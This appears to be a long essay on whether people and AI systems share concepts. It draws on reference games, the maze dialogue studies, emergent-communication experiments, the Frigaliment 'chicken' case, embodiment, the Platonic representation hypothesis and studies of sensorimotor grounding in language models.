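A perfect score in the reference game is weak evidence of where the partners' boundaries are. Suppose Ana and her assistant have two words for water between 0 and 100 degrees. Ana calls water "warm" from 40 degrees up and "cool" below that, while the assistant's boundary is 50 degrees. In each round of a reference game, they see two glasses, one below 30 degrees and one above 70, and Ana asks for the warm one or the cool one. The assistant always picks the right glass, so if they adjust their boundaries only after failures, neither boundary will move, however many rounds they play.

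Suppose they now see one glass at a time and each name it, with the temperatures drawn evenly from the whole scale. Their concepts are the same as before, but they disagree about every glass between 40 and 50 degrees, which is 10 percent of the total.

The partners would have had the same perfect record in the first game with any two boundaries between 30 and 70, so they could succeed every time and still label up to 40 percent of single glasses differently. The assistant could also succeed every time without having a boundary at all, if it took "warm" to mean "the warmer of these two".

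The partners can discover that their boundaries differ only when communication fails, and here it can fail only if a glass falls in the ten-degree gap. Each success just rules out some possible boundaries. If both partners call a glass at 42 degrees "warm", for example, the assistant's boundary can't be at 50. With single glasses drawn evenly across the temperature range, the chance that 29 glasses all miss a ten-degree gap is 0.9²⁹, or about 5 percent. Partners who have agreed 29 times can therefore be fairly confident that their boundaries are less than ten degrees apart. To be equally confident that their boundaries are less than one degree apart, they would have to agree on about 300 glasses. With the pairs from the first game, no number of successful rounds would give them that confidence.

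Partners who learn from successes are an exception. If both kept separate averages of the glasses they had called "cool" and the glasses they had called "warm", their prototypes would move to about 15 and 85 in the first game, and both boundaries would move to 50. Their categories would then agree, but the agreement would come from averaging the same examples in the same way, and no exchange would have tested it.

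### The case against shared meaning

Many psychologists expect speakers of a language to have similar concepts because they live in similar surroundings and constantly interact. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, call this the socialization hypothesis and doubt that communication depends on it. They point out how much people differ in experiments. In a 1977 experiment, agreement between people's ratings of word similarity was only 0.44 to 0.63, depending on the category. Eleanor Rosch had reported agreement of about 0.90 on which members of a category are most typical, but a large replication by Lawrence Barsalou found 0.45 to 0.50. People evidently still manage to talk about birds despite disagreeing this much about which birds are typical.

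Kabbach and Herbelot borrow an example in which one person has only ever met dogs the size of a chihuahua, and another has only met dogs at least as big as a German shepherd. They can tell each other that they like dogs and have one at home, and neither will notice anything odd. Their concepts are different but compatible, and Warglien and Gärdenfors require only compatibility for a meeting of minds.

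To study this compatibility, Kabbach and Herbelot built word spaces from seven collections of text, which stood in for different speakers' experience. Each space represented a word by the words that occur near it, and they split each space into components ranked by importance. Two simulated speakers coordinated by choosing the components that best reproduced a list of human similarity ratings. This nearly always improved their match with the list. But the chosen components were often minor ones, and when the two spaces were compared as wholes using those components, they matched each other less well. Agreement on the rated word pairs therefore didn't extend to the rest of the space.

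Kabbach and Herbelot also found that some very minor components fitted together fairly well although they were almost uncorrelated, which they interpret as compatibility without agreement. The evidence for that interpretation is fragile, because the effect almost disappeared when they removed words that only one of the two collections contained, even though such words made up just 2 or 3 percent of the text in the pair they examined. Their worked example also shows less disagreement than it seems to. It has four words, each on its own axis, and the two speakers differ only in the order of the axes. Every distance between words is the same for both speakers, so they agree perfectly on how similar the words are.

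*Language without shared meaning* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2022) makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on word spaces. Speakers can't inspect each other's concepts, so their only evidence of a difference is overt disagreement. Two people can agree that kittens are cute without agreeing on the age at which a kitten becomes a cat. On this view, speakers negotiate how to use a word in the situation at hand, and they can agree on that while holding different concepts. This is a good reason to think that speakers can't verify that they share a meaning. It leaves open how much meaning they do share, since the absence of overt disagreement is as compatible with agreement as with hidden disagreement.

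Kabbach and Herbelot go further and suggest that shared concepts could be a disadvantage. A group whose members think differently is more likely to come up with a useful new idea when its environment changes. If the idea can then spread without everyone adopting the same concepts, the group keeps the variety that produced it. They compare this to toolmaking, where people can arrive at the same sequence of actions from differently organized plans. However, they have not tested this hypothesis for language.

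### Four meanings of "C 3"

The maze dialogues show more convergence than Warglien and Gärdenfors suggest when they cite them for descriptions that were compatible but not identical. *Saying what you mean in dialogue* (Garrod and Anderson, 1987) reports 56 games played by 29 pairs of Glasgow students. The players sat in separate rooms, each looking at a maze of boxes joined by paths, and could see only their own position. Gates blocked some of the paths. To change the gates, a player had to find out where their partner was and guide them to a switch that the partner couldn't see. The pairs therefore had to keep describing locations, and they did so 1,396 times.

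The players used four kinds of description: a route ("go two along and two up"), a line of boxes and a place on it, a shape such as a rectangle, or a grid reference such as "C 4". Among 20 pairs who played twice, both partners favoured the same kind in 10 pairs in the first game and in 19 in the second. Chance would have produced about 6 such pairs.

Garrod and Anderson argue that each kind of description relies on a different mental model of the maze, so the partners had also come to picture the maze alike. One pair that described routes had trouble describing a box that was close to a corner but a long way from it by path. They could have called it "two above the bottom left-hand corner", but they struggled through a clumsy account of boxes and gaps instead, apparently because the easy description made no sense as a route.

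Players seldom reached this agreement by discussing it. They openly negotiated what their terms meant in 15 games, and the schemes they negotiated predicted only 59 percent of their later descriptions. Mostly, each player described positions using whatever rules had made sense of the partner's last description. The weakness of this method is that a player who can make sense of the partner's words assumes the partner is using the same scheme. For example, "C 3" is the middle box on a five-by-five grid whichever corner a player counts from, so partners with four different schemes could all use it correctly.

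How long such a misunderstanding lasts depends on which boxes the players talk about. Two players who count the letters from the same side but the numbers from opposite ends agree about the five boxes in the middle row and about none of the other twenty. "B 2" refers to a different box in each of the four schemes. Although "C 3" refers to the same box in all four, the maze game gives partners far more chances to discover a mismatch than Ana and her assistant got from glasses below 30 and above 70 degrees.

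### Neural agents that succeeded on noise

The maze players adapted to each other's descriptions, whereas some current language models do well at reference games without forming any pact. In an older experiment, much simpler neural networks succeeded in a stranger way. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) rebuilt a game that Lazaridou and colleagues had published a year earlier. A sender and a receiver saw the same two photographs, each showing a different kind of thing. The sender, who knew which photograph was the target, sent one of 100 symbols, and the receiver then chose a photograph. Both earned a point if the receiver chose the target.

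A pretrained vision network processed the photographs for the agents and already gave similar objects similar representations. Each agent had its own trainable layer on top. Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents to preserve these similarities, because that would have let them communicate about kinds of object. To check, they computed the similarity between each pair of test images in the sender's, the receiver's and the vision network's representations, then correlated the results.

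The agents learned to communicate in 96 of 100 runs. In those runs, the similarities that the sender and receiver assigned to pairs of pictures correlated with each other at 0.98, but each agent's correlation with the vision network was only 0.33. In the four failed runs, the agents' correlations with the network were higher, at 0.58 and 0.42. In one case, the network gave two pictures of avocados a similarity of 0.82, but the sender gave them −0.27. For pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 in the network to 0.94 in the sender.

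Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the agents pairs of random noise patterns, which contain no objects. Agents trained on photographs still found the target 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the target was switched to the other pattern, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 percent of pairs. The symbols apparently expressed a comparison between the two inputs, just as "warm" would if an assistant took it to mean the warmer of two glasses.

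The sender and receiver agreed almost perfectly with each other on which pictures were alike, so this isn't a case of partners succeeding with different concepts. But they no longer agreed with anyone outside the game. Two AI systems that learn from each other's success could therefore come to match each other while moving away from people. A human partner would probably limit the drift, since her sense of which pictures are alike is unlikely to change that much for a game.

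*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024) later found the same drift with a better vision network, DINOv2, which Vera's word-learning study also used. The agents' representations became more like each other and less like the images. Adding a training penalty that kept both agents close to the network's similarities stopped the drift, but the agents communicated no better. They still struggled with hard pairs, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree, and they still beat chance on noise. Staying close to the images did not improve performance in this game, so training for success did not encourage it.

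### What is chicken?

Commercial partners can also agree on a word without noticing that they mean different things by it, until a case comes up where the difference matters. The Swiss company Frigaliment agreed to buy chicken from an American firm, B.N.S. International Sales. According to the American Bar Association, they negotiated mostly in German but used the English word "chicken" in the contract. Frigaliment meant only young birds and, according to Quimbee's brief of the case, avoided the German word "Huhn" because it includes older birds for stewing.

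In *Frigaliment Importing Co., Ltd., v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp*, a buyer and a seller had agreed on an order for chicken but disagreed about what the word meant. "The issue is, what is chicken?" wrote Friendly (1960) in the opinion that decided the dispute. The order covered birds of 1½ to 2 pounds and of 2½ to 3 pounds, and the heavier birds in the first shipment turned out to be old stewing chickens, according to StudyBuddy Pro's brief. The buyer said "chicken" meant a young chicken suitable for broiling and frying, while the seller said it meant any bird of the genus that met the contract's terms on weight and quality. Dictionaries gave both meanings. The seller won, according to Wiki Law School's summary.

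Before the delivery, the firms had agreed on the word, the weights and the price, all of which fitted both firms' concepts. If the order had been for small birds only, they might have gone on trading without discovering that their concepts differed.

### How far harder tests narrow the range

One could reply that such cases keep arising in real life. The psychologist Gregory Murphy, whom *Avoiding Conflict* quotes as an opponent, imagines a child who thinks that "dog" means any four-legged mammal. The child would soon call a sheep a dog and be misunderstood. The two dog owners would probably also discover that their concepts differ when they tried to fit both dogs into a small car. On this view, only a narrow range of concepts still works when people talk with varied partners, face hard cases and make mistakes that have serious consequences.

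Hard cases are the most powerful of these. If Ana and her assistant name only glasses between 35 and 55 degrees, half of them fall in the gap, so the chance of missing it five times in a row is about 3 percent. Ana could do better by asking the assistant about 50 degrees, then about 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each question halves the range in which the assistant's boundary can lie, so seven questions locate it to within a degree.

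For colours, the number of questions depends on the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is flat, as in a Voronoi tessellation, three points fix it, and finding each point takes seven questions, for a total of 21. If it could have any shape, Ana would have to search along a separate line for each of the 100 × 100 combinations of the other two dimensions, which takes 70,000 questions. So if concepts have the simple geometry that Gärdenfors proposes, partners can check them with few questions.

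People rarely question each other like this, however. A speaker who wants to be understood has good reason to choose a clear case. Hard cases can also stop partners from learning to communicate. In a second game, Bouchacourt and Baroni showed the receiver different photographs from the sender's, such as one of another beaver, so that the agents would have to communicate about kinds of object. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. The successful agents represented pictures of the same kind of thing somewhat more similarly than before. But the similarities between their representations correlated with the vision network's at only about 0.4, and the best pair still identified the target 87 percent of the time when the images were noise.

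Varied partners help in a different way, by pulling a concept towards the middle of a community. Suppose the assistant talks equally often to Ana, whose boundary is at 40, and to two other people with boundaries at 45 and 60. With glasses drawn evenly, it will disagree with them least often if it moves its own boundary to 45, the middle of the three. It would then suit the household better than before, but it would still disagree with Ana on 5 percent of glasses and with the third person on 15 percent. A concept near the middle is useful with strangers, but Ana may not be in the middle. And if everyone asks only about very cold and very hot water, extra partners add nothing. In simulations with neural agents, larger populations have had mixed effects. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that languages in larger populations often don't become more structured unless researchers add another pressure,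 such as making the agents differ from one another.

A score that penalizes larger errors more heavily can rule out concepts that a right-or-wrong score allows. Suppose there are four glasses of water, at 10, 20, 80 and 90 degrees, and two words. A sensible vocabulary groups 10 with 20 and 80 with 90, while a perverse one groups 10 with 90 and 20 with 80. If the hearer only has to tell the target from one other glass, both vocabularies succeed 83 percent of the time, because the two glasses have different words in four of the six possible pairs and the hearer can guess in the other two. Now suppose the hearer has to pour water at the target temperature and is penalized by the square of the error. With the sensible vocabulary, the best guesses are 15 and 85, and the average squared error is 25. With the perverse one, the best guess is 50 for either word, and the average squared error is 1,250,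 the same as if the speaker had said nothing.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, prove a general version of this. They call a set of messages semantically consistent if

E[Var(X | m)] < Var(X),

which means that things with the same message m are, on average, more alike than things picked at random. In the example, the left side is 25 for the sensible vocabulary and 1,250 for the perverse one, and the right side is 1,250. When the hearer picks the target from randomly drawn candidates, even a strategy with the best possible score can be inconsistent. When the hearer has to reconstruct the target and loses by squared distance, every optimal strategy is consistent, under mild assumptions and provided the hearer can learn any rule. This goes some way towards explaining how agents could do so well while putting a telephone next to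 a cabin.

In these games, though, the designer supplies the distance used to penalise errors, so the penalties pass on a similarity structure that somebody already has. The penalties also weaken as partners get close to agreeing, as they did over the last few degrees in the colour game.

The reply therefore works best for concepts like "warm" in a kitchen, where awkward cases come up daily and a bad guess has visible consequences. Long success across the whole temperature scale is decent evidence that two speakers' categories agree to within a few degrees. The reply is much weaker for the concepts that worried Sotala, such as well-being and rights. Those probably vary in many ways at once, the hard cases may be rare, and there is no agreed measure of how wrong an answer is. A person and an AI system could use such words together for years and, like the two firms with the small birds, meet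 only cases on which they agree.

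## Where a shared body matters and where shared data is enough

Awkward cases of "warm" come up daily in a kitchen partly because Ana feels heat through her skin. If she asks for warm water and gets it at 60 degrees, she will notice as soon as she touches it, as would anyone else. An AI system has no skin, and Sotala listed the embodiment of human thought among the obstacles to giving machines human concepts. But a language model has learned from far more descriptions of hot water than Ana will ever read.

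A body is only one of the things that tie concepts to the world. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, a review of research on how concepts get their meaning from perception and action, also lists the situation, such as which way someone's head is turned, and regularities of the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity. A robot in Ana's kitchen is subject to the same gravity as she is and can be in the same situation, but it lacks her senses, her needs and a face whose gaze she can follow.

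### Pointing before words

In the naming game, a hearer who didn't know a word still had to know which object the speaker meant. People can manage this without language because they can see where others are looking. Warglien and Gärdenfors treat such joint attention as a meeting of minds in its simplest form. Suppose Ana points out a kettle to her friend Ben. Their attention has reached a fixpoint when four conditions hold:

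1. The kettle is in Ana's line of gaze.
2. The kettle is in Ben's line of gaze.
3. Ana sees that Ben's gaze has the right direction.
4. Ben sees that Ana's gaze has the right direction.

If only the third condition fails, Ben has found the kettle but Ana doesn't know it, so she keeps pointing. If only the fourth fails, Ana is satisfied, but Ben may be looking at the kettle for his own reasons, without knowing that she means it. Warglien and Gärdenfors call the mechanism good but fallible. It doesn't require Ana to know accurately what Ben sees, and the kettle could look quite different to him.

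A chatbot that handles only text can't meet any of these conditions. An assistant with a wide-angle camera on the wall can have the kettle in view and, with suitable software, work out where Ana is looking. But the camera faces the whole kitchen, so Ana can't tell from the lens whether the assistant has picked out the kettle or the toaster. She could tell if the assistant shone a spot of light on the kettle or outlined it on a screen. Joint attention therefore requires a visible sign of what each partner is attending to, and a machine can give one without eyes.

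Even perfect joint attention leaves open whether Ana means the kettle, its colour or its heat. Two people usually settle this the same way because they already divide the scene into the same objects. Gärdenfors (2018), in *From Sensations to Concepts*, suggests that infants learn to do this by picking up what stays constant in their sensations as they move around, such as an object's shape and size. They can attend to a single quality like colour only later, which would help explain why children generally learn nouns before adjectives. An assistant with only a heat camera might see the kettle and the hot plate under it as one warm shape. If Ana pointed and said "kettle", it would learn the word as a name for both.

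### Needs and payoffs

Shared needs can settle a choice that would otherwise be arbitrary. In an example from Warglien and Gärdenfors, two people have agreed to meet in a very large square but haven't said where. Any spot would work if both chose it, but it is raining and only one spot is sheltered, so they both go there. A delivery robot that isn't affected by rain has no need for shelter. If it has to meet Ana in the square, it can still find her if it knows that people like to stay dry, so knowing about a need can be enough to coordinate with someone who has it.

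The same goes for payoffs that shape a category. Suppose Ana calls bathwater "hot" rather than "warm" once it starts to hurt. The assistant feels nothing, but if its developers train it on her complaints, it will be penalized at the temperatures that hurt her. It then depends on Ana for every correction, whereas Ben could test the water with his own hand.

*The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction*, a review of robotics research, argues that a system can't experience properties such as "heavy" or "hot" without sensors. It also argues that a robot should understand that hot things can hurt living beings and that not everyone can lift heavy objects. A system can easily learn both facts from text, but it's harder to know how heavy a box can be before Ana, who has a bad back, would rather not lift it.

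### A partner who can't see hue

Missing senses are a more serious problem than missing needs, because they can remove a whole quality dimension. Suppose four tomatoes lie on a table: one large and red, one small and red, one large and green, one small and green. Ana's partner is a sorting machine that senses size but not hue. When she asks for the large red one, the machine can rule out the two small ones but can't tell the two large ones apart, so at best it finds the target half the time. Describing hue and size in more detail won't help. Ana would have to use another dimension that the machine can sense, for example by asking for the tomato on the left.

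Outside the test, the machine can do much better. In Ana's garden, 90 percent of red tomatoes are large and 90 percent of green ones are small. If the machine learns to say "red" for large tomatoes and "green" for small ones, it will use the words correctly 90 percent of the time. It will also succeed 90 percent of the time in a reference game where Ana asks for the red one of two tomatoes from the garden, one red and one green. The red tomato is the larger one in 81 percent of cases, where the machine succeeds, and the smaller one in 1 percent, where it fails. In the other 18 percent, both are the same size, and the machine succeeds half the time by guessing, which adds the remaining 9 percent.

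The machine's mistakes show what kind of concept it has. They are all with the exceptions, which are small red tomatoes and large green ones. If Ben drew the line between red and green in a different place from Ana, his mistakes would be with orange tomatoes of any size. On average one tomato in ten is an exception, so Ana has a slightly better than even chance of meeting one among the first seven. But if she only bought large red tomatoes and small green ones, she would never see the machine make a mistake. Even if she did see one, giving the machine more examples wouldn't give it the feature it lacks.

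A partner who can't perceive a quality such as hue has less trouble with words for kinds of things than with words for single qualities. Gärdenfors proposes that children form concepts from clusters of qualities that vary together. Suppose that two kinds of fruit differ in colour, size, firmness, smell and shape, and that each feature independently indicates the right kind 90 percent of the time. Somebody who goes with the majority of the five is right 99.1 percent of the time. A partner who can't perceive one of them, and guesses when the other four are split, is still right 97.2 percent of the time. In these examples, a partner who can't perceive hue does ten percentage points worse on "red" but only about two points worse on "tomato".

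### Concepts learned from text

A language model trained only on text is an extreme version of the sorting machine. It has no sensory dimensions, but it has an enormous record of what people with senses say. *Language writ large* argues that such models completely lack the link that people's senses and actions create between words and things, and that some of the models' coherence might come from constraints inherent in human language at scale.

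A model can get surprisingly human structure from this record. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied a version of Llama 3 70B trained only to predict the next piece of text, with no later training on human feedback. They gave it definitions of everyday objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word, in this case "moon". After 24 examples, it gave exactly the right word 89 percent of the time. The researchers then treated the internal state from which the model produced each word as the model's representation of the concept.

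A rule based on prototypes used these representations to sort objects into categories such as animals and food, and it agreed with people's sorting 91 percent of the time. The representations could also place objects on scales, such as animals by speed or size. The correlation with human ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 scales, and the median correlation was 0.82.

The match was looser for similarity. People had looked at pictures of three objects at a time and chosen the odd one out. The model's representations predicted their choice 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Because people disagree with each other, no prediction could do better than about 68 percent. So text took the model a little over half the way from guessing to that limit. An older method, which gives each word a single fixed position, got about 30 percent of the way.

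The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared its representations with a map built from people's similarity judgments, the biggest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape. The sorting machine would lead us to expect this, since text often mentions what an object is for, but much less often that it is shiny.

The model didn't reach this agreement by talking to the people in the experiments. That is a problem for any theory that traces all shared meaning to partners adjusting to each other. It is less of a problem for the broader idea that communication produces shared meaning, because the training text records many exchanges in which other people made themselves understood, and the model may have learned the meanings they came to share.

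### One structure for every learner?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose a different explanation, that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and texts are like shadows of the same events, and a good enough learner could reconstruct those events from either. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer representations are suitable, so capable models should become more alike. Sotala similarly suggested that there is one best way to organize a given kind of data.

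Huh and colleagues tested this with pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. A vision model turns each picture into a point, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each pair, they found the pictures nearest to the picture and the captions nearest to the caption, then counted how many pairs appeared in both groups. If four of the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a harbour have captions that are also among the ten nearest to its caption, the overlap is 40 percent. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to overlap with those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, the ones that could do more tasks were also more alike.

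If this is right, a person and an AI system could end up with much the same similarity structure without ever meeting. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different sensors may limit how far representations can converge, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. The sorting machine and Ana receive different data about the same tomatoes, and no amount of learning will add hue to the machine's data.

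Later tests have also weakened the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated networks can appear to be similar just because they are large. Some measures compare all the distances in two spaces at once, and their score for unrelated spaces grows roughly in proportion to

d / n,

where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of items. Since bigger models usually have more dimensions, they score higher by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A deeper network gives them more attempts, like a student who sits a multiple-choice test a thousand times and reports only the top mark.

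The overlap between nearest neighbours is much less affected by the number of dimensions. With k neighbours and n items, its chance level is k / (n − 1), or 1 percent for ten neighbours among 1,001 items, whatever the size of the model. Gröger and colleagues corrected every measure in the same way, by pairing each picture with a random caption and counting only the similarity beyond what these random pairs produced. The convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared. Pictures and captions still shared neighbours to a significant degree, but the distances between those neighbours no longer agreed.

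This is a weak kind of similarity agreement. Suppose Ana and her assistant consider glasses of water at 10, 12, 30, 32, 80 and 82 degrees, and the assistant's internal scale puts them at 10, 12, 30, 32, 45 and 47. Every glass has the same nearest neighbour for both of them. If both take the glass at 10 degrees as the prototype of "cool" and the one at 80 as the prototype of "hot", and draw the boundary halfway between, Ana's boundary is at 45, so she calls the glasses at 30 and 32 cool. The assistant's boundary is at 27.5 on its own scale, so it calls the same two glasses hot. Shared neighbours help partners extend a word to very similar items, but they don't ensure that the partners draw its boundary in the same place.

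Other critics accept that there is some alignment but question what it means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that better performance is linked to greater alignment only under the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) agrees that models of different kinds of data can align, but objects to invoking Plato. On Huh and colleagues' account, the underlying reality amounts to a probability distribution over events, and representations couldn't converge to that because it isn't a representation.

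*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an older difficulty from philosophy. The sorting machine has an internal state that goes with red tomatoes 90 percent of the time. That state could stand for redness, largeness, or being either red or large, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which. Methods that compare how representations vary together have the same weakness, so researchers using them may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared concept.

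According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis implies that if brains share the ideal representation too, whatever moves models towards it should also make them more like brains. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama's representations predicted activity across much of the visual cortex while people looked at pictures of objects, although the model had learned only from text. But in the areas that process visual input first, the map based on people's own judgments explained more activity that Llama's representations missed than the other way round. The agreement seems closer for what an object is than for how it looks.

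### Feelings, senses and movements

If bodies matter, models should do worse on qualities that depend more on the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), using about 4,400 words that people had already rated on 18 dimensions. Seven were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience the thing by tasting it, and five concerned actions with different parts of the body. Four models from 2023 and early 2024 rated the same words.

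The researchers tested whether a model's ratings resembled a person's ratings less than another person's did. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six sensory and motor exceptions came from GPT-4. The gaps varied widely in size, as these examples show. Each figure is the average distance between the human–human and model–human correlations, in standard deviations. A negative figure means the model's ratings were closer to people's than people's were to each other.

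| Rated quality | GPT-3.5 (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM 2 (text) | Gemini 1.0 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Sensations inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Actions with hand or arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |

A model whose answers are near the human average can be closer to people than they are to each other, because the difference between two people includes both people's quirks.

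The ratings test something easier than a sense of taste, so GPT-4's column is weaker evidence for learning without a body than it appears. At first the models kept answering that they had no body, so Xu, Peng and colleagues asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. A model can know that people taste soup and don't taste justice without knowing which two soups taste alike. The researchers also used the ratings to measure how similar the words were to each other, combining all the dimensions in each group. On this measure, the GPT models matched people least on movement, while the two Google models did about equally badly on movement and the senses.

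Adding images seemed to help most with dimensions closely related to sight, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of a dimension's relationship to sight accounted for 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 across the 18 dimensions, and for 26 percent between the two Google models. Xu, Peng and colleagues present this as an association, with good reason, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. Its gap with humans on taste also almost vanished, although taste and sight are practically unrelated in the human ratings. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome such models as a way to separate what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts. Doing so cleanly would require pairs of models that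 differ only in whether they were trained on images.

Newer models still show a gap on abstract words, where one might least expect it. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what came to mind for words like "justice". They sorted the answers into types, such as emotions, social matters and word associations, and compared how often each type came up for each word. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and other internal states. The original words were German and the models saw English translations, which may account for part of the difference. But a second experiment with different words and types gave almost the same result, at 0.33 against 0.91.

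When the same models rated words directly, for example on how strongly they relate to emotion, the best one reached 0.76 against a human limit of about 0.89, and larger models did better. The models evidently have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it unprompted the way people do. If Ana asks her assistant how emotional a word is, the answer will probably sound right to her, but when she only mentions justice in passing, the two of them may start from quite different associations.

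The models in this study also resembled each other much more than they resembled people. So convergence among AI systems, which is most of the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, doesn't show that they converge with people. The models could all be converging on a structure typical of systems trained on text.

### People and robots with different senses

People who have been blind from birth are the closest human parallel to the sorting machine. They learn colour words without seeing colours, but otherwise have the same needs and much the same body as sighted speakers. Studies of what they know about colour seem to conflict at first. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which people blind from birth learned about colour mainly through inference and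 differed markedly from sighted people in what they knew.

Both could be right if the studies tested different things. People often talk about how colours relate, as when they say that orange is a reddish yellow. They have less reason to mention an object's colour when everyone present can see it. Someone who relies on talk to learn about colour could then judge the similarity of colours much as other people do and still not know the colour of many objects. A language model trained on text should show the same pattern, and its trouble with the colours of objects fits this.

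The parallel between blind people and models is limited. A blind person can learn shapes by touch and can have a hand guided to the kettle. A model can do neither, but it has far more text. Xu, Peng and colleagues mention an estimate that the text used for models like GPT-3 would take a person 20,000 years to read. If people who have never seen colour learn about it from a lifetime of ordinary conversation, something besides the quantity of language must be helping them. Their other senses and the chance to ask questions are obvious candidates.

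Even with the missing sensor, a system needs time to learn to use the new input. Gärdenfors points out that some blind people who gain sight have trouble perceiving depth, and that anyone with new glasses needs a while before they can walk down stairs safely. In both cases, the person has to connect the new input to what they can do. Similarly, a camera would give Ana's assistant data about hue, but the assistant would still have to learn which differences in hue people care about.

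Robots make it possible to vary senses and bodies deliberately. In a simulation described in *From Continuous Observations to Symbolic Concepts* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2020), a tutor taught a learner words for simple objects. The tutor used the word that best distinguished one object from the others, and the learner worked out which of its own measurements mattered for that word and their typical values. For "blue", these might be 44, 76 and 215 on its three colour channels. Nevens and colleagues used the method with both simulated measurements and measurements that software extracted from images. They point out that robots exchanging raw numbers would easily misunderstand each other when they saw a scene from different angles or in different light. A word avoids this because each robot can link it to its own numbers. But to learn a colour word, the learner still needs at least one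 measurement that changes with colour.

This experiment changes where the learner's measurements come from, but not what it can do with the objects. Nevens and colleagues also describe earlier robots, by Ugur and colleagues, that formed concepts from the effects of their own actions. Such a robot's concept of a ball combined round features with rolling when pushed and disappearing when lifted, because the ball then rolled off the table. A robot without an arm could not have learned these effects by acting.

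Partners with different arms might form different concepts. A robot with a suction cup can easily lift a pane of glass but may fail with a sponge, while Ana would find the sponge easier. If each formed a concept of "easy to pick up" from experience, their concepts would differ even if both had perfect eyesight and unlimited data. This is still a prediction, but researchers could test it by having robots with different hands play a reference game and then sort new objects.

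### A prediction for each domain

The evidence and the missing-dimension argument suggest how closely an AI system without a human body is likely to agree with people in different domains. The grades below apply to current training methods, which use a lot of text and often images.

| Domain | Expected agreement | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and kinship | Nearly complete | Nothing specific to these concepts | The whole grade |
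| Colour | High with images, partial from text alone | Colour is the largest gap in Llama's text-only representations; small models with images name typical colours well and others less well | That better vision would close most of the rest |
| Taste | Good for familiar foods, poor for new ones | How much people taste a thing, with gaps from almost none to very large | Which tastes are alike |
| Pain | Good for its causes, poor for its quality and degree | Ratings of sensations inside the body; too few internal states in free answers | Everything specific to pain |
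| Effort and grip | Poor when size and weight are misleading | Similarity between words in the motor dimensions, where GPT models match people least | That the missing body is the reason |

Number doesn't depend on any particular sense. As Gärdenfors notes, the number of things in a collection stays the same wherever and whatever they are. Ana can count knocks, stairs or coins and report the result in text without losing anything. Kinship words can mostly be defined in terms of each other. An aunt is a parent's sister, or in many families also the wife of a parent's brother. Partners may disagree about whether a stepmother's sister is an aunt, but a shared body wouldn't settle that.

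The order of taste and pain is less certain. In three of the four models that Xu, Peng and colleagues tested, taste had the larger gap. Taste comes higher here because much of it depends on substances such as salt, sugar and acid, which instruments can measure, so a system could get a substitute for the missing dimensions. Pain is much harder to measure this way. But people can't compare their pains directly either, so the human agreement that a machine would have to match may be low.

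Xu, Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap in movement concepts. People may write less about how they move, or these concepts may depend more on having moved. More text would help in the first case but not in the second. Exceptions could show which explanation is right, as they did with the tomatoes. Weight is usually a good guide to effort, but a heavy suitcase on wheels is easy to move, and a light mattress is hard to carry alone. Researchers could collect less familiar cases of this kind and test them on a model trained on ordinary text, the same model after extra training on descriptions of movement, and a model trained on a robot's experience of lifting things. If the descriptions helped as much as the lifting, the original model would have needed more data rather than a body.

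## What happens when people and language models play together

Ana and her assistant may see a figure differently and still find words that identify it to both of them. Reference games can measure how often people and language models do this.

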